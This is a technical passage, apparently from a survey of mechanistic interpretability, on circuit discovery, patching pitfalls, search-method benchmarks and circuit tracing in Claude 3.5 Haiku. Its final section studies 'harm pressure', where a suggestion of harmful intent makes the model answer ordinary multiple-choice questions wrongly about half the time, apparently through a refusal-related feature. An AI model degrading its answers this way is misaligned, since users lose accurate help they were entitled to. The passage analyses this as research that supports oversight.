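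Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues think it does. In their account, some later parts already oppose the signal in the intact model, and their opposition fades as the signal does. Of the 81 downstream directions they measured, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the size of the intervention, and 52 of those worked against the signal. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead show no response at first and then a jump. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. The evidence covers one true-or-false task and the indirect-object circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. Their account explains much of the compensation in those settings well, but the other three heads may need a different explanation.

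Larger models may compensate less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the same amount of direct contribution, 0.5 logits, from the heads that retrieve the name in six Pythia models. The model with 410 million parameters compensated fully and ended slightly above its original score, while the one with 12 billion lost 0.38 logits. Much of the difference came from heads that lower the score of a name the model is already predicting. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model could recover less by reducing this suppression. It still had active backups, and preventing selected heads from adjusting lowered its score by another 0.30 logits. The trend also appeared in the OPT model family, though only on this task.

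In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues also changed weights, which is closer to training than switching heads off. They very coarsely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest model. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. A developer who checked only the output after a similar change would badly underestimate the damage to the heads.

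Compensation is less of a problem for finding a circuit than for predicting what a change to it will do. As Rushing and Nanda argue, a search only has to establish that a part matters, and partial repair usually leaves a noticeable effect. Hidden backups need a different test, so Gong and colleagues first remove the known heads, then look for heads whose ablation has become more damaging. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. It requires the analyst to know the main heads already.

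### Testing a whole explanation

A circuit is usually presented with an explanation of what each part does, but a large ablation effect does not show that the explanation is correct. Causal scrubbing tests the explanation by making every replacement that should be harmless if it is correct. Suppose the claim is that a certain head carries only the position of the repeated name. The analyst can then replace its activation with one from a prompt that has different names in the same positions. If the model still answers correctly, the result is consistent with the claim, but a drop in performance means the head was supplying something that the explanation left out.

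Interchange interventions test the opposite kind of prediction, that a replacement will change the answer in a specific way. The analyst writes a simple causal model of the task, with a variable such as "which name is repeated", and says which activation represents that variable. They then replace this activation with its value from another prompt and check whether the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. The usual score is the share of prompt pairs on which the two agree. Agreement is stronger evidence than showing that the behaviour breaks, because many kinds of damage can break a behaviour but few will produce one particular wrong answer.

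### When a patched direction misleads

An interchange intervention can also replace a single direction in the activations instead of a whole head or layer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction until patching it produces the predicted answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use.

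The paper illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. Neuron 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is connected to the output, say with a weight of 2, but is always 0. Neuron 3 copies the input and passes it to the output, so it alone produces the network's output. Activations from a run with input 1 are then patched into a run with input 0. Patching neuron 3 changes the output from 0 to 1. Patching the direction that weights neurons 1 and 2 equally sets both to ½, and the output becomes 2 × ½ = 1. Both patches change the output by the same amount, but the second does so by activating neuron 2, which no real input does.

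Patching neurons 1 and 2 in full sets them to 1 and 0, and the output stays at 0. A single direction therefore has a larger effect than the pair of neurons that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. A direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and in this network the other direction contributes −1. They cite an indirect-object case from the 2023 paper in which a learned direction scored 46.7 percent and the whole state −8 percent. They also found that the usual training objective for DAS encourages such results because it keeps rewarding larger effects. Training the direction to match the effect the network itself produces removed most of the excess.

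In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that the 2023 paper's definition of an illusion would also classify correct explanations as illusions. If a model spreads a variable over several neurons, a correct direction may well include some neurons that look inactive or disconnected on their own. They attributed the illusions reported in real language models to how the paper had trained and evaluated its directions.

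Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how serious the risk is by planting hidden pathways in four language models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines hidden pathways as units, directions or small circuits that stay inactive on natural inputs but influence behaviour under an intervention. When the planted pathways left visible traces in individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" ran mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range.

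This partly supports both sides. A search for the strongest direction will use a hidden pathway if one exists, but the older models seem to have few. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30 percent of its successes on subject-verb agreement at the final token depended on abnormal activity. Their test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia could be underestimates.

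### What to report

Anyone who uses a patching or ablation result to justify a training decision should state:

- which parts they replaced, at which token positions, and whether they did so singly or together;
- the clean and corrupted prompts, and exactly what differs between them;
- the direction of patching;
- the replacement value, including the data behind any average;
- the output measure, with raw scores as well as normalised recovery;
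- whether later parts and the final rescaling were free to respond;
- for a learned direction, its training objective and the effect of patching the whole state at the same place.

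## Searching for a circuit automatically

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by hand, tracing one path after another through GPT-2 small. That model has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, but *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) counts 32,491 connections in it. There are so many because each head reads from every earlier part three times, once each for its query, key and value (the information it copies). The number of connections therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Llama 3.2 1B has 386,713 connections and Llama 3 8B has 1,592,881. At one minute per connection, a person working 40 hours a week would need about three months to check GPT-2 small and nearly 13 years to check Llama 3 8B.

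Checking connections one at a time would also miss backups. Even 20 connections form more than a million possible circuits, so automatic methods have to find a good circuit without trying every combination. Most score every part or connection, then select some of them to form the circuit, following the two stages that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

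### Removing connections one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the closest to what a person would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as recursive ablation that keeps only the connections whose removal clearly harms performance. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold.
2. Begin at the output and move back towards the input, taking each part's incoming connections one by one.
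3. Replace what the connection carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and measure how far the model's predictions move.
4. If they move less than the threshold, leave the replacement in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore the connection.
5. The connections that remain at the end are the circuit.

ACDC tests each connection with all earlier removals still in place, which partly deals with backups. In the earlier example where the output is max(a, b), removing a alone changes nothing, so ACDC drops it. The output then depends entirely on b, so ACDC keeps b. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but omits a, and it would have omitted b instead if ACDC had tested b first. A developer who retrained only b to remove the behaviour would find that a still produced it.

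ACDC is also slow. According to Wu and Barez, this kind of scoring takes two runs of the model per connection for every prompt. *PAHQ* (2025) speeds ACDC up by doing part of the arithmetic at lower precision. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium, the predictions of PAHQ's circuit differed from the full model's by a KL divergence of 0.85 (0 means identical), compared with 3.20 for the much faster gradient method described next.

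### Estimating every connection at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each replacement instead of carrying it out. For a connection from one part to a later one, the score is

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂v

where a and a′ are the sending part's output on the clean and corrupted prompts, M is the output measure, v is the receiving part's input, and the gradient ∂M/∂v comes from the clean run. The analyst runs the model on both prompts, saves the activations, and makes one backward pass to get all the gradients. Scoring a connection then takes one multiplication of two vectors, so the number of model runs is the same for a thousand connections as for a million.

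The analyst can build the circuit by keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring connections or every connection that scores above a threshold. The analyst can also start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring connection that leads into a part already in the circuit, which avoids including parts with no path to the output.

EAP assumes that M changes linearly as the activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value. Suppose M is min(z, 1), and z is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true change in M is 0 − 1 = −1. But M is flat at z = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and EAP predicts a change of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, which would lead it to discard a connection that the output depends on completely.

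EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient along the path between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 when z is below 1 and 0 when z is above 1, so its average between 0 and 2 is one half. The estimate becomes (0 − 2) × ½ = −1, which is correct. In practice, the method samples a few points on the path. If it samples five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is −0.8.

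In a real model, the usual version of EAP-IG moves the token embeddings in a straight line from corrupted to clean, but the activations deeper in the model do not follow a straight line, so the average is no longer exact. Sampling the path more finely does not fix this. EAP-IG's scores also vary between samples of prompts from the same task, and some connections' scores change sign.

Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with a relevance signal. The signal starts at the output and moves back through the model, and hand-written rules for each kind of operation determine how much passes to each input. A common rule for a nonlinear function passes back the ratio of its output to its input. For min(z, 1) at z = 2 that ratio is one half, so the estimate is again −1, this time from a single backward pass. The estimate is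 correct here because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 1, the true change would be 0, which EAP-IG would estimate correctly, but relevance patching with this rule would give (1 − 2) × ½ = −½.

An analyst can also correct quick estimates with a few exact measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors follow a pattern. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error, and the same components were wrong in the same direction from prompt to prompt. Their method patches a small sample of parts exactly, takes the median error and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time on checking the largest estimates. For a part's average effect over many prompts,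 corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75 to 79 percent on a factual task. The method estimates each part's effect separately, and Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

### Learning which parts to keep

Mask-based methods search for a whole set of parts at once. They give every part or connection a number α between 0 and 1, called its mask, and run the model with

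α × (its own activation) + (1 − α) × (its activation on the corrupted prompt).

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks. The usual objective rewards keeping the model's original behaviour and adds a penalty for each part kept. All the masks act in the same run, so a part's value depends on what else is in the circuit, a dependence that EAP and its variants ignore. However, the penalty's size needs careful tuning, and each setting produces a circuit of only one size.

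Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, got rid of the penalty. Their method, MAttr, learns a score sᵢ for each part. At every training step it draws a random circuit size k and sets the masks to

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is whatever value makes the masks add up to k. Since k keeps changing, the scores have to work for circuits of every size, and one training run gives a complete ranking. Running two older mask methods at a series of sizes cost about 50 times as much and still gave worse circuits. The paper also proves that a single step of MAttr, under plain gradient descent, gives on average a form of integrated gradients. Mask learning can therefore begin roughly where EAP-IG stops and go on to correct its mistakes.

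MAttr looks for parts that can support the behaviour when everything else is replaced. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the set of heads whose replacement does the most damage. Its method, JuntaLearner, draws sets of heads, patches each set together and raises the scores of heads in damaging sets. It starts with large sets, which expose a head and its backups together, then shrinks them to tell the members apart. It can also hold later heads at their clean values so they cannot compensate. In the indirect-object circuit, ordinary patching gave the main name movers a group effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Holding varying sets of later heads fixed changed these to 1.16 and 0.60, which matches the accepted account of the circuit.

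Starting with large sets improved the results in all three models tested, but holding every eligible later head fixed worsened the results in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of objective also mattered. Across 15 combinations of model and task, MAttr's circuits preserved the behaviour better in eight, while removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage in twelve. Anyone planning to train a circuit has to decide before the search which of these properties the plan relies on.

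### Regression without interventions

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, published in June, do without patching and gradients altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations, and tries to predict each later activation from the earlier ones:

xⱼ ≈ A₁ⱼx₁ + A₂ⱼx₂ + …

It fits the coefficients A by minimising the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values. This penalty, known as the lasso, pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. It treats each nonzero coefficient as a connection whose direction follows the order of the model's layers.

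The team tested accuracy on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Over 16 synthetic tasks and the indirect-object task, CircuitLasso got an average of 3.16 connections wrong per circuit, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per task, compared with 34 for EAP and 49 for EAP-IG. About four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections. A nonlinear version got an average of 2.84 connections wrong but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one, losing the speed advantage.

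A regression can link two activations that rise and fall together even when neither affects the other. When Yin and colleagues applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often appeared in the same sentences. They present the result as a map of dependencies and warn against reading its coefficients as causal effects. This seriously limits the method's use in training, where a developer needs to know what will happen after a change.

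They also tried the method on a practical problem of domain generalisation, which means handling data that differ from the training set. The task was to predict a person's profession from a short biography. Profession was correlated with gender in the training data, so a classifier could do well there by detecting gender, but the two were independent in the test data. The team used the regression to rank SAE features by their influence on the prediction, picked out the gender-related ones by hand, set them to zero and retrained the classifier.

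On Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso raised accuracy from 70.8 to 96.9 percent. SHIFT, which finds the features by patching, reached 96.0 percent, and a probe on a few SAE features reached 95.0 percent. CircuitLasso took 125 seconds and SHIFT took 1,056, not counting the time people spent interpreting features. CircuitLasso's advantage over the probe was larger in smaller models, at 4.6 points in Gemma 2 2B and 10.2 points in Pythia 70M.

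This is a good result for feature selection, but it provides little evidence about circuits. The ranking used features from a single layer and none of the connections between layers. The team retrained only a small classifier that takes the language model's activations as input, not the language model itself. Yin and colleagues attribute the small gain in accuracy to editing separate features and claim no benefit from learning a circuit.

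### What a search costs

The table below compares the number of model runs for 100 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, counting each forward or backward pass as one run. It assumes 20 points on the path for EAP-IG and 5,000 training steps for MAttr, with one pair per step.

| Method | GPT-2 small (32,491 connections) | Llama 3 8B (1,592,881 connections) |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 6.5 million | 319 million |
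| EAP | 300 | 300 |
| EAP-IG | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Relevance patching | 300 | 300 |
| MAttr | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| CircuitLasso | 100 | 100 |

Each run takes longer in the larger model, and CircuitLasso's figure doesn't include the regression, which needs compute that grows with the square of the number of activations it covers. CircuitLasso is therefore guaranteed to have an advantage over EAP-IG only under certain conditions, such as when the prompts are long enough relative to the number of places the analyst wants to connect.

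Exact patching remains practical for coarse parts such as attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed 97 minutes to patch every attention head of Llama 3.1 8B on their slowest task, while JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes. In the two smaller models, exact patching was two to eight times faster than JuntaLearner. The approximations therefore offer little to an analyst who only needs to rank the heads of a small model.

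Bhaskar and colleagues learned masks for the connections in CodeLlama 13B, the largest model in which any of these methods has searched for a whole circuit among the model's own parts. ACDC has been run on models up to GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, using the faster PAHQ version. EAP-IG and MAttr have been run on Llama 3.1 8B, and CircuitLasso on Gemma 2 9B, though only for the single-layer test above. Zhang and colleagues studied models up to Qwen3 32B, but they estimated the effects of individual neurons without assembling a circuit. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) lists a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but it searches through cross-layer transcoders, so its circuits describe an approximation of the model.

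### Comparing the methods on one benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 so that researchers could compare search methods on the same problems. Its circuit track has four kinds of task:

- the indirect-object task;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the prompt has just called brown;
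- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set.

MIB uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It pairs a model with a task only if the model answers at least 75 percent of the task's questions correctly.

MIB measures faithfulness for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 percent of the graph upwards, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better and 0 means the circuits match the full model exactly. CPR has no upper limit, because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does if it leaves out the parts that work against that answer.

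Arad and colleagues report the results of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition in which three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Each cell below gives CPR and then CMD on test data hidden from the entrants. The two numbers come from different circuits, because a method can select helpful connections for CPR and connections with large effects in either direction for CMD.

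| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC hard set, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 2.08 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.22 |
| Combined methods | 2.43 / 0.03 | not run | not run | not run |
| Stable connections | 1.89 / 0.02 | 2.39 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.01 | not run |

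The "combined methods" entry, by Mondorf and colleagues, averaged the scores from three versions of EAP with those from a learned mask. The "stable connections" entry, by Nikankin and colleagues, recalculated EAP-IG's scores on many resamples of the data and dropped connections whose scores had inconsistent signs. It did well on most tasks but had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain EAP did better, at 0.09. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their method reached a CPR of 2.24 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but only 0.35 in Qwen.

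Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best, and the competition did not compare how much computation the methods used. Measured by CMD, all the methods in the table are almost perfect on the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks, but randomly chosen connections also score about 0.75 on these tasks. The hard science questions are a better test, on which EAP and EAP-IG fall well short of the full model.

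MAttr has since taken first place on the public leaderboard, which ranks methods by CPR. In September 2026 it averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score that high means its circuits favor the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released for heads and MLP blocks, and found that most of the circuits' lead in CPR came from this overshoot. They also summed 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations of model and task, for a maximum score of 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0. MAttr overshoots because its training objective, the logit difference, rewards it. A developer who wants to know how the model normally behaves should not choose a method by its place on this leaderboard.

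### A whole task or a single prompt

Each circuit in MIB describes a whole task, such as two-digit addition, because the method averages each connection's score over many prompts. This suits a developer who wants to train a skill, since an update to the weights affects every prompt that uses them. But the average can mislead. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that one circuit per task doesn't show whether the model uses different mechanisms for different examples.

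The alternative to finding a circuit for a whole task is to find the one behind a particular answer. CircuitLasso can do both with SAE features. Its coefficients rank the features for a whole dataset, and multiplying them by the activations on one prompt ranks the features for that prompt. Single prompts are harder for gradient methods because no averaging cancels out the noise. Wu and Barez tested EAP-IG on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and limited the circuits to 1,000 connections. The circuit for the whole task recovered about 65 percent of the model's performance, but circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50 percent on average. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, EAP-IG needed about a quarter of all the connections in Llama 3.2 1B to beat a random selection.

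Wu and Barez improved on this by writing nine paraphrases of each question, finding a circuit for each version, and keeping the circuit that best reproduced the answer to the original. The chosen circuits used 1.3 percent of the model's connections and reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 on MMLU, where 1 is a perfect match. EAP-IG needed about half of the model's connections to do as well when run on the original question alone.

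Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question used to score them favours lucky ones, so part of the gain may be chance. For an indirect-object prompt, Wu and Barez found that 66 of the 500 connections appeared in the circuit for every version of the prompt and in the circuit for the whole task. This suggests a common core, but most of each circuit depended on the wording. If a developer froze or trained the connections from one such circuit, many of them could be irrelevant when the question is reworded. Other researchers get single-prompt circuits by searching inside a replacement model built from transcoders, which makes the search easier but adds the replacement's own errors.

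## Tracing circuits in production language models

The best-known circuits found through a replacement model come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents the method, which was developed mostly on an 18-layer research model. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released five months before both papers appeared in March 2025.

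### Replacing the MLP blocks

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that imitates all the MLP blocks together. It has a set of features at every layer. A feature at layer 3 reads the residual stream there and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at layer 3 and at every later layer. In symbols,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

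where x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of the MLP output. Training sets the matrices E and D, and JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero. As with an SAE, training balances the reconstruction error, here summed over the layers, against a penalty on active features.

Letting a feature write to many layers makes the graphs simpler. If several consecutive MLP blocks strengthen the same concept, separate transcoders represent it as a chain of near-copies, whereas a CLT can use one feature. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

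The second step is to replace the MLP blocks with the CLT and leave the attention heads in place. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it. Small errors build up because errors at one layer change the input to the next.

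Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a separate, corrected copy for each prompt, which they call a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends and the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream, and freeze these values in the copy. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's approximation of it.

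The copy now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms correct any difference. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work the same way, and they can respond differently as soon as someone changes an activation. Similarly, the tangent line 2x − 1 meets the curve x² at x = 1, but at x = 2 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 4.

### From one prompt to a graph

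With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of this activation adds to the target feature's input. The weight w counts every direct route from source to target, whether the signal stays at one position in the residual stream or a frozen attention head carries it to another. Routes through a third feature count as separate connections. In full,

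w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ) · J(ℓ) e(t)

where the sum runs over the layers from the source up to the one before the target, d(s,ℓ) is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, e(t) is the direction that the target reads, and J(ℓ) describes how the frozen model carries a signal between the two.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, so the connection has strength 4 × 0.5 = 2. If all the other incoming connections add up to 1.5, the input to "say Austin" is 3.5, and the feature activates if its threshold is lower than that. Unlike the scores from edge attribution patching, which are estimates, these connection strengths add up exactly to the feature's input, but only in the local replacement model.

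The graph's nodes are active features, the prompt's tokens, possible output tokens and the error terms. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so an analyst who traces an answer back to one cannot trace it any further.

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers then prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output, either directly or through other nodes. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by 20 percent. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers manually group features with similar roles. They tried clustering algorithms, but none worked for every case.

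At this point the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers inhibit a group of features in that model, usually by setting the group's activation to a negative multiple of its normal value. They then check whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Some agreement is automatic, because the intervention holds a range of layers at chosen values and direct effects within that range must therefore match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues put the most trust in changes to the model's final output, which do not have this problem.

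Ahmad and colleagues found that zero ablation can overshoot, and a negative multiple goes further still. A negative multiple can show that a feature group is able to change the answer, but it is a poor measure of how much the group normally contributes.

### How Haiku names the capital of Texas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

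The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together then activated "say Austin". The shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this route.

The team settled the labels and groups before measuring interventions. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When the team inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

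In the best test, the team swapped one state for another. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the matching "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". As with other interchange interventions, getting the predicted answer is stronger evidence than merely breaking the behaviour. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

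The parts of this circuit are features of the CLT, a second network that is not deployed, so before training a developer would have to work out which weights of the real model correspond to them. Neurons avoid this problem. Ameisen and colleagues say that the later steps of their method also work with neurons, and Arora and colleagues used neurons to analyze the same Dallas question in Llama. Even so, if a developer retrained only the two-step route, the model could still reach the old answer through the shortcut.

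Sometimes a circuit also lets researchers predict which part of an answer will change, but not what it will change to. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features handles the rough size of the sum and another handles its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

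Circuit tracing also found evidence that Haiku plans rhymes before it starts writing a line, which was hard to guess from the output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Steering these features at the line break changed the final word, while steering them at any other token had no effect. The researchers found such planning features in about half the poems they tried. The other poems may involve no planning, or the CLT may have no features for the planned words.

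### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for those the team believes it found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A developer who needs to know why a model misbehaves on a particular prompt can't switch to one that is easier to analyze, and these figures suggest that a graph will probably not explain the misbehavior.

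The largest known gap is that the graph doesn't explain attention patterns. Because these patterns are frozen, the graph shows what each head copies from earlier tokens but not why it attends to those tokens. In the induction circuit, the graph would show information about C moving forward to the end of A B C A B, but it would miss the match between the final B and the earlier one, which is the circuit's main step.

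In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model correctly completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traced the three letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but showed almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. Their intervention experiments also kept attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't reveal such an effect either.

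Pruning adds another source of doubt, because the analyst has to choose where to stop. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured the effect of this choice using public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows one graph pruned at three settings. Each threshold is the share of total influence that the retained nodes or connections must account for, and the last column is the share of influence on the output that still flows through the pruned graph.

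| Node threshold | Connection threshold | Connections kept | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 625 | 78% |
| 80% | 98% | 6,917 | 88% |
| 90% | 99% | 25,478 | 93% |

All three settings are defensible, yet the largest graph has about 40 times as many connections as the smallest. Parekh proposes keeping only the connections that appear at every setting. In this run, those were the 625 connections of the smallest graph, so the "consensus" was the same graph that the tightest setting produces on its own. It retained 78 percent of the influence, compared with 73 percent for a graph Parekh made from the 625 most influential connections in the largest one.

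Parekh also ran a patching test on the original models with 20 prompts. The test zeroed a random half of the layer-and-position slots in each model and then restored some of them from a normal run. Restoring slots that appeared in the consensus graph recovered more of the correct token's score than restoring matched slots outside it (p = 0.0004). This is good evidence that the graph identifies slots that matter. It is weaker evidence about the individual features at those slots, and no evidence about whether the 625 connections between them are right. Parekh states that agreement between settings does not make a connection causal.

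### Harm pressure and the missing attention step

Anthropic's team later found a way to study how features affect where a head attends. The query and the key that a head compares are both sums of contributions from features, so the head's score for an earlier token also splits into a sum, with one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature:

score = Σ a(i) a(j) q(i) · k(j)

Here q(i) is what feature i contributes to the query per unit of activation, and k(j) is what feature j contributes to the key. A positive term increases the head's attention to the token, and a negative term reduces it.

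In *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used this approach to explain a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. The researchers call this effect harm pressure and present their explanation as preliminary.

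They considered three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changed what the model treated as true, but a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases. The second was that the attention heads picked the right option as usual and a later part of the model reversed the choice. If so, the heads should still have attended more to the right option, but often they did not.

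The evidence supported the third explanation, that something interfered with the heads' selection. Normally, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer supplies part of the query, a "correct answer" feature supplies part of the key, and their positive interaction draws the heads to the right option. Under harm pressure this interaction remains, but a "refuse and redirect" feature also contributes to the query and interacts negatively with "harm detection" features in the key. That negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. As a result, the two options received similar attention scores, and the wrong one often scored slightly higher.

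An accuracy of 48.1 percent fits this account well because random guessing would give about the same score. A model that reliably identified the right answer and then chose the other one would score close to zero. The result looks more like interference than a consistent strategy of deceiving the user.

Suppressing the single "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is strong evidence that the effect runs through attention. Strengthening "harm detection" on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent, but suppressing it on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer. The team suggests that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many layers and features. Parts of the activations that the features did not capture also interacted with "refuse and redirect".

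The researchers made this repair by changing activations while the model was answering. They did not retrain the model, alter its weights or choose any training data. The repair changed only one feature, so it did not need the whole circuit, but the circuit analysis helped the team choose that feature and showed where it acted.

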